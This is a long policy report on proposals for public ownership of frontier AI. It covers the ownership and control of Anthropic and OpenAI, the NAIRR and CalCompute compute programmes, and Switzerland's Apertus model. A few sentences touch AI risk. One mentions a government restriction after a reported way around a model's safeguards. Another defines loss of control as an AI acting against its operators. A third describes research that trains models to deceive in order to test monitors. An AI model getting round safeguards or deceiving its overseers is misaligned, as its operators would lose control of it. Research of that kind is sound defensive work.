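# Public ownership and public-option proposals for frontier AI development

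## What public ownership of frontier AI could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few private companies build nearly all of them. Proposals for public ownership would give governments or other public bodies some part of this industry, such as the data centres, a share of the profits, or the companies themselves. The proposals have little else in common, and calling all of them "nationalization" hides most of what people disagree about. Khanna (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?*, a newspaper column opposing nationalization, that the better question is "nationalise what, exactly, and how much?"

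### The companies and their owners

Three companies lead the field in late 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). Pejic thinks, mainly on financial grounds, that OpenAI is already falling behind. Meta and SpaceX also train large models but have much less of the market, and Microsoft and Amazon work mostly with other firms' models. China has its own private and semi-private developers.

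A frontier lab, meaning a company that builds frontier AI, has three things that a government might want: its staff, its compute and its model weights. Compute is the specialized chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model. Staff can resign, which matters a good deal for the more drastic proposals.

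Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. It sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each and separately sold 313 million non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The two sales raised about $119.5 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By December 1 the shares had passed $110. Google already owned a large stake. Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing court documents, that Google held roughly 14 percent and was contractually limited to 15 percent. Amazon also has a large stake, though part of it was then in convertible notes whose terms neither company had disclosed.

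OpenAI has not gone public. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). After the company reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the business, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Later share sales will have reduced those stakes somewhat. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has invested a total of $64.6 billion and holds about 13 percent, according to a Chinese news report on its results, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation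 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, is part of a listed company that also owns a search engine, a cloud business and a line of AI chips. The lab has no share price of its own, and a government that wanted to own it alone would first have to separate it from the rest of the company.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $21 billion in three months. "Adjusted" usually means that the figure leaves out items such as share awards to staff, so the full cost is probably higher. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which implies spending of about $17.5 billion. At that pace, each company spends roughly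 $70 billion to $85 billion a year. A good part of this pays for serving customers, and a public laboratory with fewer users could avoid some of it. The companies' long-term commitments are larger. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies, puts Anthropic's contracts for compute at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. These are one commentator's totals, but even if they are far off, a public body that wants to match the frontier labs needs a budget far outside the normal range for science funding.

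### Ownership, control and regulation

Ownership means holding title to something and receiving the profit from it, control means deciding what it does, and regulation means setting limits on it from outside. Anthropic is an example of how a party can have one of these without the others, though people tend to assume that whoever has one has all three.

Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic but, as shareholders, have almost no say in its decisions. Their Class N shares earn the same money as ordinary shares but carry no vote except where the law requires one.

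At Anthropic, control does not depend on a claim to the profits. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before listing, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, also without economic rights, that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The founders also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together these make up very roughly a tenth of the company, but the founders' voting majority does not depend on them.

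Finally, a government can regulate an AI company without holding shares or votes in it. In June 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a reported way of getting around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a decision that officials, cloud providers and labs seem to have improvised. "Regulation" may therefore be too strong a word, but the government did impose a limit from outside, without needing to buy a stake in the company.

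A public fund that bought every Anthropic share on sale to ordinary investors would make a great deal of money if the company did well. But it could not outvote the founders when they agreed, because ordinary shares together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the split among ordinary shareholders, so the fund would have influence then. Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

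OpenAI has a milder version of the same split between ownership and control. Microsoft came out of the 2025 reorganization with slightly more equity than the Foundation, but only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The attorneys general of Delaware and California helped decide who would control OpenAI, though they owned no stake in it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that their agreements with the company led to safety commitments, including a veto for the nonprofit over new model releases.

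Governments can gain extensive control over AI companies without owning them, a process called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review describes a range of government control that starts with mandatory reporting, moves through conditions on release and classified work inside the labs, and ends with outright seizure. According to the same account, China has little need to own its AI companies because it already has many ways to direct them, from model registration to the allocation of compute.

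### From funding research to running the only project

The proposals for public ownership form a rough ladder, in order of how much they take into public hands.

1. Funding research. Governments pay universities and institutes to study AI. The public gets the results, and the companies carry on as before.
2. Owning compute. A public body buys chips and data centres and gives researchers, small firms and government agencies time on them.
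3. Building a public model. Public institutions train an AI model themselves and offer it to everyone. Switzerland's Apertus is a working example.
4. Holding shares. The state takes part of the equity of private AI companies, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public share in AI companies belongs here.
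5. Owning whole companies. Under nationalization the state becomes the owner. Socialization is a wider term for a transfer to collective control, which may mean control by workers or users as well as by the state.
6. Running the only permitted project. One government, or several together, builds advanced AI and forbids everyone else to.

Some proposals span more than one of these steps. A "CERN for AI", a proposed multinational public laboratory named after the European particle-physics centre, could combine research money, compute and model-building. The steps are also not ordered by cost. At its stock market listing price, 1 percent of Anthropic would cost $15 billion, enough to pay for a lot of public computing.

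The biggest difference among these proposals is between building a public model and holding shares in AI companies. Proposals that stop at building a public model add something publicly owned and leave the companies alone. A public option does this by providing a service that competes with private ones but has no power to replace them. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for such services, wants public AI to be available to everyone free or at cost, ultimately controlled by the public, and funded securely enough that nobody can later turn it into private property. The economic argument is that a decent low-cost alternative pressures private providers to serve customers well, since customers can leave. The network also thinks regulation alone is too weak, because it lets a society slow AI development but not direct it.

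The network argues that a public option would make other developers' AI safer because public developers, free of the pressure to beat a rival, would work out good safety practices for others to copy or for governments to require. This benefit seems to depend mostly on governments requiring the practices. A company that cuts corners to stay ahead has no obvious reason to imitate a slower competitor, and if the law compels it to, the improvement comes from the law rather than the public developer's example.

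In every option from shareholdings upward, the public takes over part or all of what private companies now have. Ownership alone isn't enough for the last step, which also requires a ban on all other developers. Khanna doubts that such a ban could hold. States can fence off reactors and inspect uranium plants, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders and through universities and freely downloadable models. This is a strong objection to public control of AI in general, but a weaker one at the frontier, where a project costs tens of billions of dollars a year and needs data centres that are hard to hide. Khanna partly concedes this, saying that the case for state control is strongest for the top layer of models, weaker for chips and power, and close to nil for the thousands of firms that build applications.

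### Two constituencies

Public ownership of AI interests two groups that often distrust each other. The left is concerned about wealth and power. A handful of firms may soon run systems on which whole economies depend, and economic power on that scale tends to become political power. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, whose case Khanna sets out before answering it, make this argument along with one about safety. The argument is often joined by a claim that the public is owed a return because public money paid for decades of the underlying research and the models learned from text that everybody wrote. The other group, longtermists, holds that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They are concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic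 or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted. Longtermists worry that competing companies will spend too little on preventing this. A company that holds a model back for three more months of testing bears the whole cost in lost sales, while everyone benefits if a disaster is avoided, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. Researchers have built formal models of such races. Many on the left suspect longtermism of neglecting people alive now, and many longtermists think the division of profits is secondary if the technology might kill everyone. The two groups can still back the same policy, but probably not the same version of it. A yearly dividend from AI shares would meet much of the left's complaint but do little about extinction. A closed government project under military guard might reassure some longtermists but would alarm most of the left.

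### Three yardsticks

The two groups want different things, so it is more useful to ask separately whether a proposal would make AI development safer, whether it would make it slower, and whether it would make it more accountable. Asking whether a proposal would work is too vague.

"Safer" means less chance of serious accidents, misuse, or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. One policy can reduce some of these risks while increasing others. For example, a state laboratory might protect its model weights from thieves better than a company does, but the state might then misuse the model itself.

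If public ownership delays new AI capabilities, the delay may be harmful or beneficial. Khanna predicts that nationalized labs might well produce safer AI but would very likely be slower and less capable, because bureaucracies favour caution over rapid trial and error, and counts this against nationalization. Someone who thinks alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend) is running behind would welcome the same delay, but patients waiting for a drug that AI might help find would not. If one country holds back its own labs while others carry on, the world may get the same capabilities only slightly later, from another country. Public money does not always slow progress, since cheap public compute lets more people work on AI, which should speed it up if anything.

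"More accountable" means that identifiable people must answer to the public and can be removed. The people who oversee today's labs are already identifiable. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs Anthropic's trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, is another trustee. Bret Taylor chairs the OpenAI Foundation. They also have real powers. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that pressed for stronger public safeguards in OpenAI's restructuring, the Foundation can halt the release of a model. But voters cannot dismiss any of these people, and Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot dismiss its trustees either. State ownership would replace them with a minister or an agency head, who could at least be replaced after an election. The value of that depends on how much the public can see, and a government that regards frontier AI as a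 military asset will want to disclose very little.

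## Public computing power: NAIRR and CalCompute in the United States

The United States has one national programme for public compute, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). California passed a law in 2025 to plan a state programme, CalCompute, but has apparently not funded it yet.

### How researchers get the machines

The simplest arrangement is for one public body to buy the machines, house them and employ the people who run them. The arrangement in California's law is close to this. NAIRR, which is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, mostly pools equipment that belongs to others. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide for applicants, lists federal supercomputers, credits for commercial cloud services, datasets and pre-trained models among its resources.

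The intended users are researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. They apply with a project and, if successful, receive computing time but no cash. Granted describes a monthly cycle that is separate from NSF's grant competitions. Free computing time tends to attract more requests than the machines can handle, so somebody has to choose among the projects, and that choice is most of the influence over AI that such a programme gives a government.

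Several budgets cover the running costs. NSF pays for coordination, and whoever lends a machine presumably still pays for its power and upkeep.

### NAIRR after the pilot

NSF launched NAIRR in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. By the autumn of 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were among those partners. NSF now counts over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

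The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will operate a single web portal, coordinate the lenders and train users. They cannot use the award to buy computers or fund research, according to GrantExec's copy of the funding notice, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award comes to $7 million a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spent that much in a little under an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NAIRR because other budgets cover the cost of its machines. The Texas centre, for example, is also in charge of a separate NSF supercomputing facility that NAIRR users will need for their largest projects.

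Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, but five years of funding does not guarantee permanence. The article also reports that NSF began terminating many grants in April 2025, after Elon Musk's former cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, judged them too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled work was on detecting deepfakes. Researchers who depend on public compute are exposed to this kind of decision. Voters can eventually remove the officials responsible, but a project that loses its computing time halfway through may not survive until the next election.

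NAIRR also depends on the companies it is supposed to be an alternative to. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, calls it "not truly public" for this reason. The leading AI firms contribute much of what researchers use, and they could presumably stop. Researchers might also hesitate to use a company's credits for work that could reflect badly on its models. But the partnerships let NSF start quickly and without a large hardware budget.

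The Genesis Mission, a separate federal programme, has far more direct access to government machines. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It combines the supercomputers and scientific data of the Department of Energy's national laboratories so that scientists can use them to train specialized models and build AI agents. The Energy Secretary is responsible for implementing it, and the president's science adviser leads the effort across agencies. Bruch reports that the NAIRR centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, describes the centre as aligned with the mission, since it gives researchers outside the laboratories access to computing and data. Genesis is public in the sense that the state controls it, but the order sets scientific and security goals and gives outside researchers no general right to computing time.

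### CalCompute's two bills

CalCompute began as a small part of California Senate Bill 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill of 2024. The bill called for a consortium to plan a public cloud computing cluster and report by January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after a fight mostly about its safety rules for developers.

Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, an economic policy advocacy group, urged lawmakers to save the computing plan in a 2025 commentary for CalMatters. Foster compared compute to a highway system and argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control too much of it. A public cluster would operate alongside the companies' own and serve startups as well as researchers. Foster cited New York's Empire AI, a $400 million computing project by a group of universities, as evidence that a state could build one.

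Wiener brought the plan back in a second bill, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for a consortium of 14 unpaid members: four from universities and national laboratories, four technical experts, three from labour organizations and three representing groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. They must design a platform that is "fully owned and hosted", with its own expert staff, and try to place it within the University of California. They must also report on what CalCompute would cost, who would govern it and how it would choose its users. The consortium then dissolves, and building the cluster would require a further decision by the legislature.

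The bill provides no money, and its last clause on CalCompute suspends the whole scheme until the legislature appropriates some. The legislature has not done so, according to *Primary Documents*, a page from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which is lobbying for the funds. The coalition also says in *What the Consortium Does* that the consortium cannot form until the legislature appropriates the money.

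The coalition's pages are undated, but budget documents from 2026 are consistent with its account. The April *Agenda* of Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 (2026) lists no CalCompute request for the Government Operations Agency, which is supposed to host the consortium. *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) includes items as small as $5 million but nothing for CalCompute. The report is due on January 1, 2027, and its entry in the state's register of reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* (Government Operations Agency), shows no filing. Missing the deadline would probably not break the law, because the duty to report takes effect only once there is funding.

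A nonprofit also named CalCompute is trying to write the report anyway. It has asked donors for about $13,700, with $10,000 to rent computing power and the rest for language-model tools. The law assigns the report to the official consortium, so the agency could ignore the nonprofit's version.

California's public colleges are moving towards something similar on their own. The community college system wants $21 million from the state next year for a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The University of California is considering the idea but has made no formal proposal, and has just announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. These projects are mainly meant to replace subscriptions. The University's previous OpenAI contract cost at least $10 per user per month. Running an existing model for students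 takes far less compute than training a new one.

### What a public cluster could train

The National Research Platform, a public system led from the same San Diego centre that runs NAIRR, has 1,465 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. According to Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*, 82 institutions contribute these GPUs, which academics can use free of charge. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs, according to Marketplace (2025). A single cluster of 100,000 GPUs is therefore a modest assumption for a frontier lab.

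This comparison assumes that every chip is an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its rated peak, and a well-run training job might get 40 percent of that. The target is 10^26 operations in total, the amount above which SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The table also includes a hypothetical state cluster with Empire AI's $400 million budget, assuming each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building and network.

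| Cluster | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Research Platform, if it were one machine | 1,465 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 5.4 years |
| Imaginary $400 million state cluster | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| Frontier lab cluster | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 days |

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, that it learns from. In 90 days the National Research Platform's chips could therefore train a model with 70 billion weights on about 11 trillion tokens. That model would be similar in size to the largest that public institutions in Europe have trained on their own supercomputers, but far from the frontier.

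Even this comparison overstates the public system's relative capacity. Its chips are spread across 126 data centres, about a dozen in each on average, while a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links. Many of the public chips are probably weaker than an H100, and hundreds of users share them. The frontier labs also have newer and faster chips than those the table is based on. In practice, the public platform is good for running existing models, adapting them and training small ones.

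### Is compute the bottleneck?

The usual case for public compute assumes that a lack of chips holds outsiders back. In Marketplace's version, academics worked out many of the ideas behind today's AI, but recent advances came from making models bigger, which only a handful of companies can now afford.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, casts doubt on part of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more ability out of the same number of operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of those totals have typically been too high.

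If that is right, the hypothetical $400 million cluster could do as much computation in a year as went into training most of those models. A public laboratory with the same chips but only published methods would still produce a weaker model than Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its best methods. It could probably match what the labs had achieved some time earlier, as good methods leak out or other people rediscover them.

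Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. A lab with 100,000 chips can run many experiments at a meaningful scale before it starts on the model it will release, while an academic with a few dozen chips has to guess which results will hold up. More public compute would therefore help outsiders contribute, but a programme meant to match the labs would also need people who know how to use it.

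### The Vanderbilt proposal and the problem of staff

Sitaraman and Pascal want such a programme. Under their plan, the federal government would build public data centres, run its own cloud service on them, organize public data for training, and employ enough specialists to develop models itself. Private companies would continue to operate, under rules similar to those for railways and telephone networks. For instance, a cloud provider might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or stay out of building models.

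The paper responds to the argument that America needs to leave its largest technology companies alone in order to beat China. Sitaraman and Pascal think depending on a few companies is itself a security risk. Their example is Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine has used in its war with Russia, where one owner, Elon Musk, could decide what a military operation was able to do. A supplier without rivals can also raise its prices, or withhold a service because its leaders dislike a policy. Having its own system as an alternative would give the government bargaining power, even if it still bought most of its AI from companies. Its own experts could also judge whether a company's offer was good.

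They also make an argument about catastrophe. Like the longtermists, they think companies spend too little on safety. If a dangerous system does emerge, they argue, it would be better if public employees who work in a classified facility and answer to Congress dealt with it first, rather than executives under pressure to release it.

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and previously worked in government supercomputing, objects to almost all of this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood answers that no such people exist in AI. He argues that the government would have to pay specialists more than the president's $400,000 salary to compete with the labs. Even that would not be enough, he says, because ambitious researchers dislike slow decisions and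 workplaces where poor performers stay for life.

Lockwood's other main objection is cost. Most of the money for a public system would go on duplicating existing data centres and models, long before anyone applied them to poverty or disease. A public system would also depend on annual budgets. When Congress failed to pass one while Lockwood was doing government work, a contractor kept paying Lockwood's salary, but a data centre full of idle GPUs loses a great deal of money in a few days. Lockwood also doubts that the government's largest supercomputers could finish training a trillion-weight model, as opposed to running it for a few steps to publish a paper.

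The objection about pay is hard to answer for a public laboratory at the frontier, and it has probably become stronger since 2024. Anthropic's stock market listing put a public price on its employees' shares, and no government agency can offer anything like them. The objection is much weaker against NAIRR or CalCompute, because running a shared cluster is a different job from inventing new training methods, and the centres in San Diego and Texas already have people who do it. Lockwood in fact praises NSF and the Department of Energy for decades of successful work with private partners.

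That praise suggests a compromise in which contractors would run a large public project and the public could still own the machines and the results. Contractors already run several of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Oak Ridge, and they usually have more freedom over pay than a federal agency does. Sitaraman and Pascal would not like this much, because they blame outsourcing for the government's lack of expertise, but it may be the only realistic way to staff such a project.

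### Safety research and speed

Both sides agree that safety researchers need access to advanced models. Sitaraman and Pascal conclude that the government should have the means to build its own models for public employees and independent nonprofit researchers to test. Lockwood calls that "not tractable, full stop" and would rather build trust with the companies. Lockwood is probably right that a full public rival to the frontier labs is not feasible at present costs. But if researchers rely on a company's cooperation, the company can decide what they see.

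Public compute lets researchers work on models whose weights anyone can download, but no amount of it lets them examine the weights of a Claude or GPT model unless the company agrees. With a downloadable model, they can study how it represents information, train it to behave deceptively and test whether a monitoring method catches it, or check whether another team's result holds up. Much of this work needs only a modest number of chips, though it is unclear how far the findings apply to much stronger systems.

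How much safety research a programme produces also depends on who gets the computing time. NAIRR's stated goals include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and trust, but the first goals listed are accelerating AI and the discoveries made with it. CPS-VO lists achievements in agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described CalCompute as a cluster for "AI research and safety testing". The enacted law calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" but reserves no computing time for testing. The Governor of California (2025) listed CalCompute under innovation. People who support public compute for safety reasons should probably ask for a fixed share of the time, since safety projects otherwise have to compete with other work, such as cancer research.

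On balance, these programmes are likely to speed AI up slightly. They add little to the world's stock of chips, and most of their users apply AI to other sciences rather than work on the frontier. But if Kaplan is right about algorithms, the effect could be out of proportion to the number of chips. An academic who finds a more efficient training method on public machines will normally publish it, and every frontier lab can then use it on a far bigger cluster, and can also try to hire the academic.

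## Publicly built models: Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Public computing time is mostly useful to researchers. Other people need a finished model, and public institutions in Europe have started to train them. Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025, and OpenEuroLLM, a consortium co-funded by the European Union, released Prelude 9B in early December 2026. Both projects aim for fully open models, which include the training data and code as well as the weights. Open-weight models usually include only the weights, so outsiders can't check how they were trained.

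### The public-option argument

In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) argue that a US federal agency should build general-purpose AI models and offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable price. (Nathan Sanders is a researcher affiliated with Harvard, not the senator.) The three writers point out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon control about two-thirds of the market for the cloud computing that AI developers use, and they expect AI built by corporations to serve corporate interests.

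Under political oversight, the agency would make the main design decisions, including what data to train on, how to shape the model's behaviour and whose interests to put first when reducing harm. Companies could keep selling their own models and could also build products on the public one. But to keep customers, they would have to match or beat "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices". The writers compare this to a public health insurance plan that competes with private insurers.

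They cite ride-hailing as a warning. Investors subsidized Uber and Lyft for a decade, which drove out competitors until the two companies could raise prices. A public competitor could survive a price war like that because it doesn't need to make a profit, but only as long as the legislature keeps funding it.

This baseline does not include openness, so a public option could in principle keep its model weights private. Many supporters of public AI add openness to the baseline, and both European projects treat it as essential.

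The argument depends on customers being able to switch. Switching is often easy for software developers. Prelude, for example, works with the standard programs for running language models. It is harder for an organization that already keeps its documents and does its daily work in Microsoft's or Google's products.

The public model also has to be good enough for the task. An office that needs letters translated can use a fairly modest model. A company that wants an AI agent to work alone on its software for a day can't use that model at any price, so the public option doesn't lower what it pays. The public option could lower prices for simpler tasks, but free open-weight models from private companies already hold those down. A public model may therefore be most useful for improving how developers behave, such as how they treat the owners of training data. It will influence other developers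 in this way only if customers care about such conduct or governments write it into their purchasing rules.

Finally, the funding has to last. Sanders and colleagues suggest an agency roughly the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a $1.65 billion budget in 2023. This looked generous when they wrote, because OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees. OpenAI now spends at a rate of about $84 billion a year, and the proposed agency would have about 2 percent of that. They also admit that American politics is volatile and say that nobody should uproot an essential technology every four to eight years, but they offer little on how to stop a new government from doing so.

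### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus (Latin for "open") is the best test of these conditions so far. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GPUs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it was in languages other than English.

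The larger model ran on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs over several months. The team estimates that the main run used about 6 million GPU hours and 6.74 × 10^24 operations, not counting failures and downtime. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost about $12 million. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the whole programme, which includes other research models, has received more than 10 million GPU hours from CSCS and money from the ETH Board, the universities' supervisory body.

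The project is unusual mainly for its treatment of training data. Many websites carry a small file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. AI developers who respect these files normally follow the version in force when they collect a page. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions to everything in its archive, back to 2013. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed articles that others had copied from its site ten years earlier. It checked the million largest English-language sites in its data and the million largest in other languages. The filtering removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the rest.

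The team also used only code with permissive licences, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and dropped the 5 percent of documents that scored most toxic in each of nine languages.

This is a stricter standard than most developers follow, but it is looser than the one Sanders and colleagues propose, which would train public models on public-domain works, material the government has licensed, and data that citizens have agreed to share. Apertus uses an opt-out system. If the team found no robots.txt file for a site, it treated the text as usable, and an author whose work appears on someone else's site has no say. A model trained only on text whose owners had actively agreed would have far less training data and would probably be a good deal weaker.

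### Preventing memorization

Copyright owners also worry that a model will reproduce their work word for word. To reduce this risk, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. In normal training, a model learns to predict every token in a passage, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of this process, about 2 percent for Apertus, so the model never trains on predicting the complete passage. A formula decides whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so it skips the same tokens each time the passage appears.

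To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. The overlap was about as low as for books that the team had not planted. Exceptions included Shakespeare, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these texts with slightly different line breaks or spacing, which changes where the gaps fall, so the model can learn from one copy what the program hid in another. The model reproduced only 22 of 10,672 test passages mostly intact, but the weakness affects any widely copied text, including popular copyrighted work such as song lyrics.

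### Whose values?

Sanders and colleagues want the public to help decide how a public model behaves. The Apertus team made a modest start by writing a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, which draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and asking 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. Excluding neutral responses, 97 percent were in agreement.

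Agreement this high is not very informative, because few people would object to principles such as "preventing harm". It is harder to decide what a model should do when two principles conflict, and respondents ranked resolving value conflicts among the less important principles. The researchers chose both the principles and the respondents, so the survey was closer to market research than to political oversight, but they plan to open the charter to wider participation.

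To apply the charter, the team used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score Apertus's answers on controversial topics against the text. The team then trained Apertus towards the higher-scoring answers. Scores from a Chinese company's model therefore helped determine what counted as following Swiss values. The team published these methods, and few companies disclose as much about theirs.

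### Test scores

The team released the weights, versions saved at different points in training, the code, the evaluation tools and scripts for rebuilding the training data, under licences that allow commercial use. The table compares the team's published scores for the larger Apertus model with those for OLMo 2, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and two open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All scores are percentages from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

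| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten tries (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
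| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus trailed Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, models of the same size released in 2024, nine months to a year before it. On the science test, it scored only slightly above the 25 percent that guessing would earn. The American and Chinese models did better even on questions about Switzerland. However, Apertus beat Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, and it was strong on regional and cultural knowledge among fully open models.

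Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It accepts images and audio, and is better at reasoning, following instructions and using tools, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5*. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

### Who uses it

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times and never use it. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions.

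Apertus's clearest success is in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, which has chosen it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in several languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own machines to prepare a daily newsletter and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. AI Singapore adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, partly because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

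Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first release and more often indicated when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on the measure Liip cares about most, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not used Apertus for clients.

These cases fit the public-option argument fairly well, though on a small scale. The customers who chose Apertus cared about privacy, languages or transparency, and it could do the work they needed. There is no sign that any company has lowered a price or changed its data practices in response, and seventy deployments would be too few to cause that.

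### Prelude 9B

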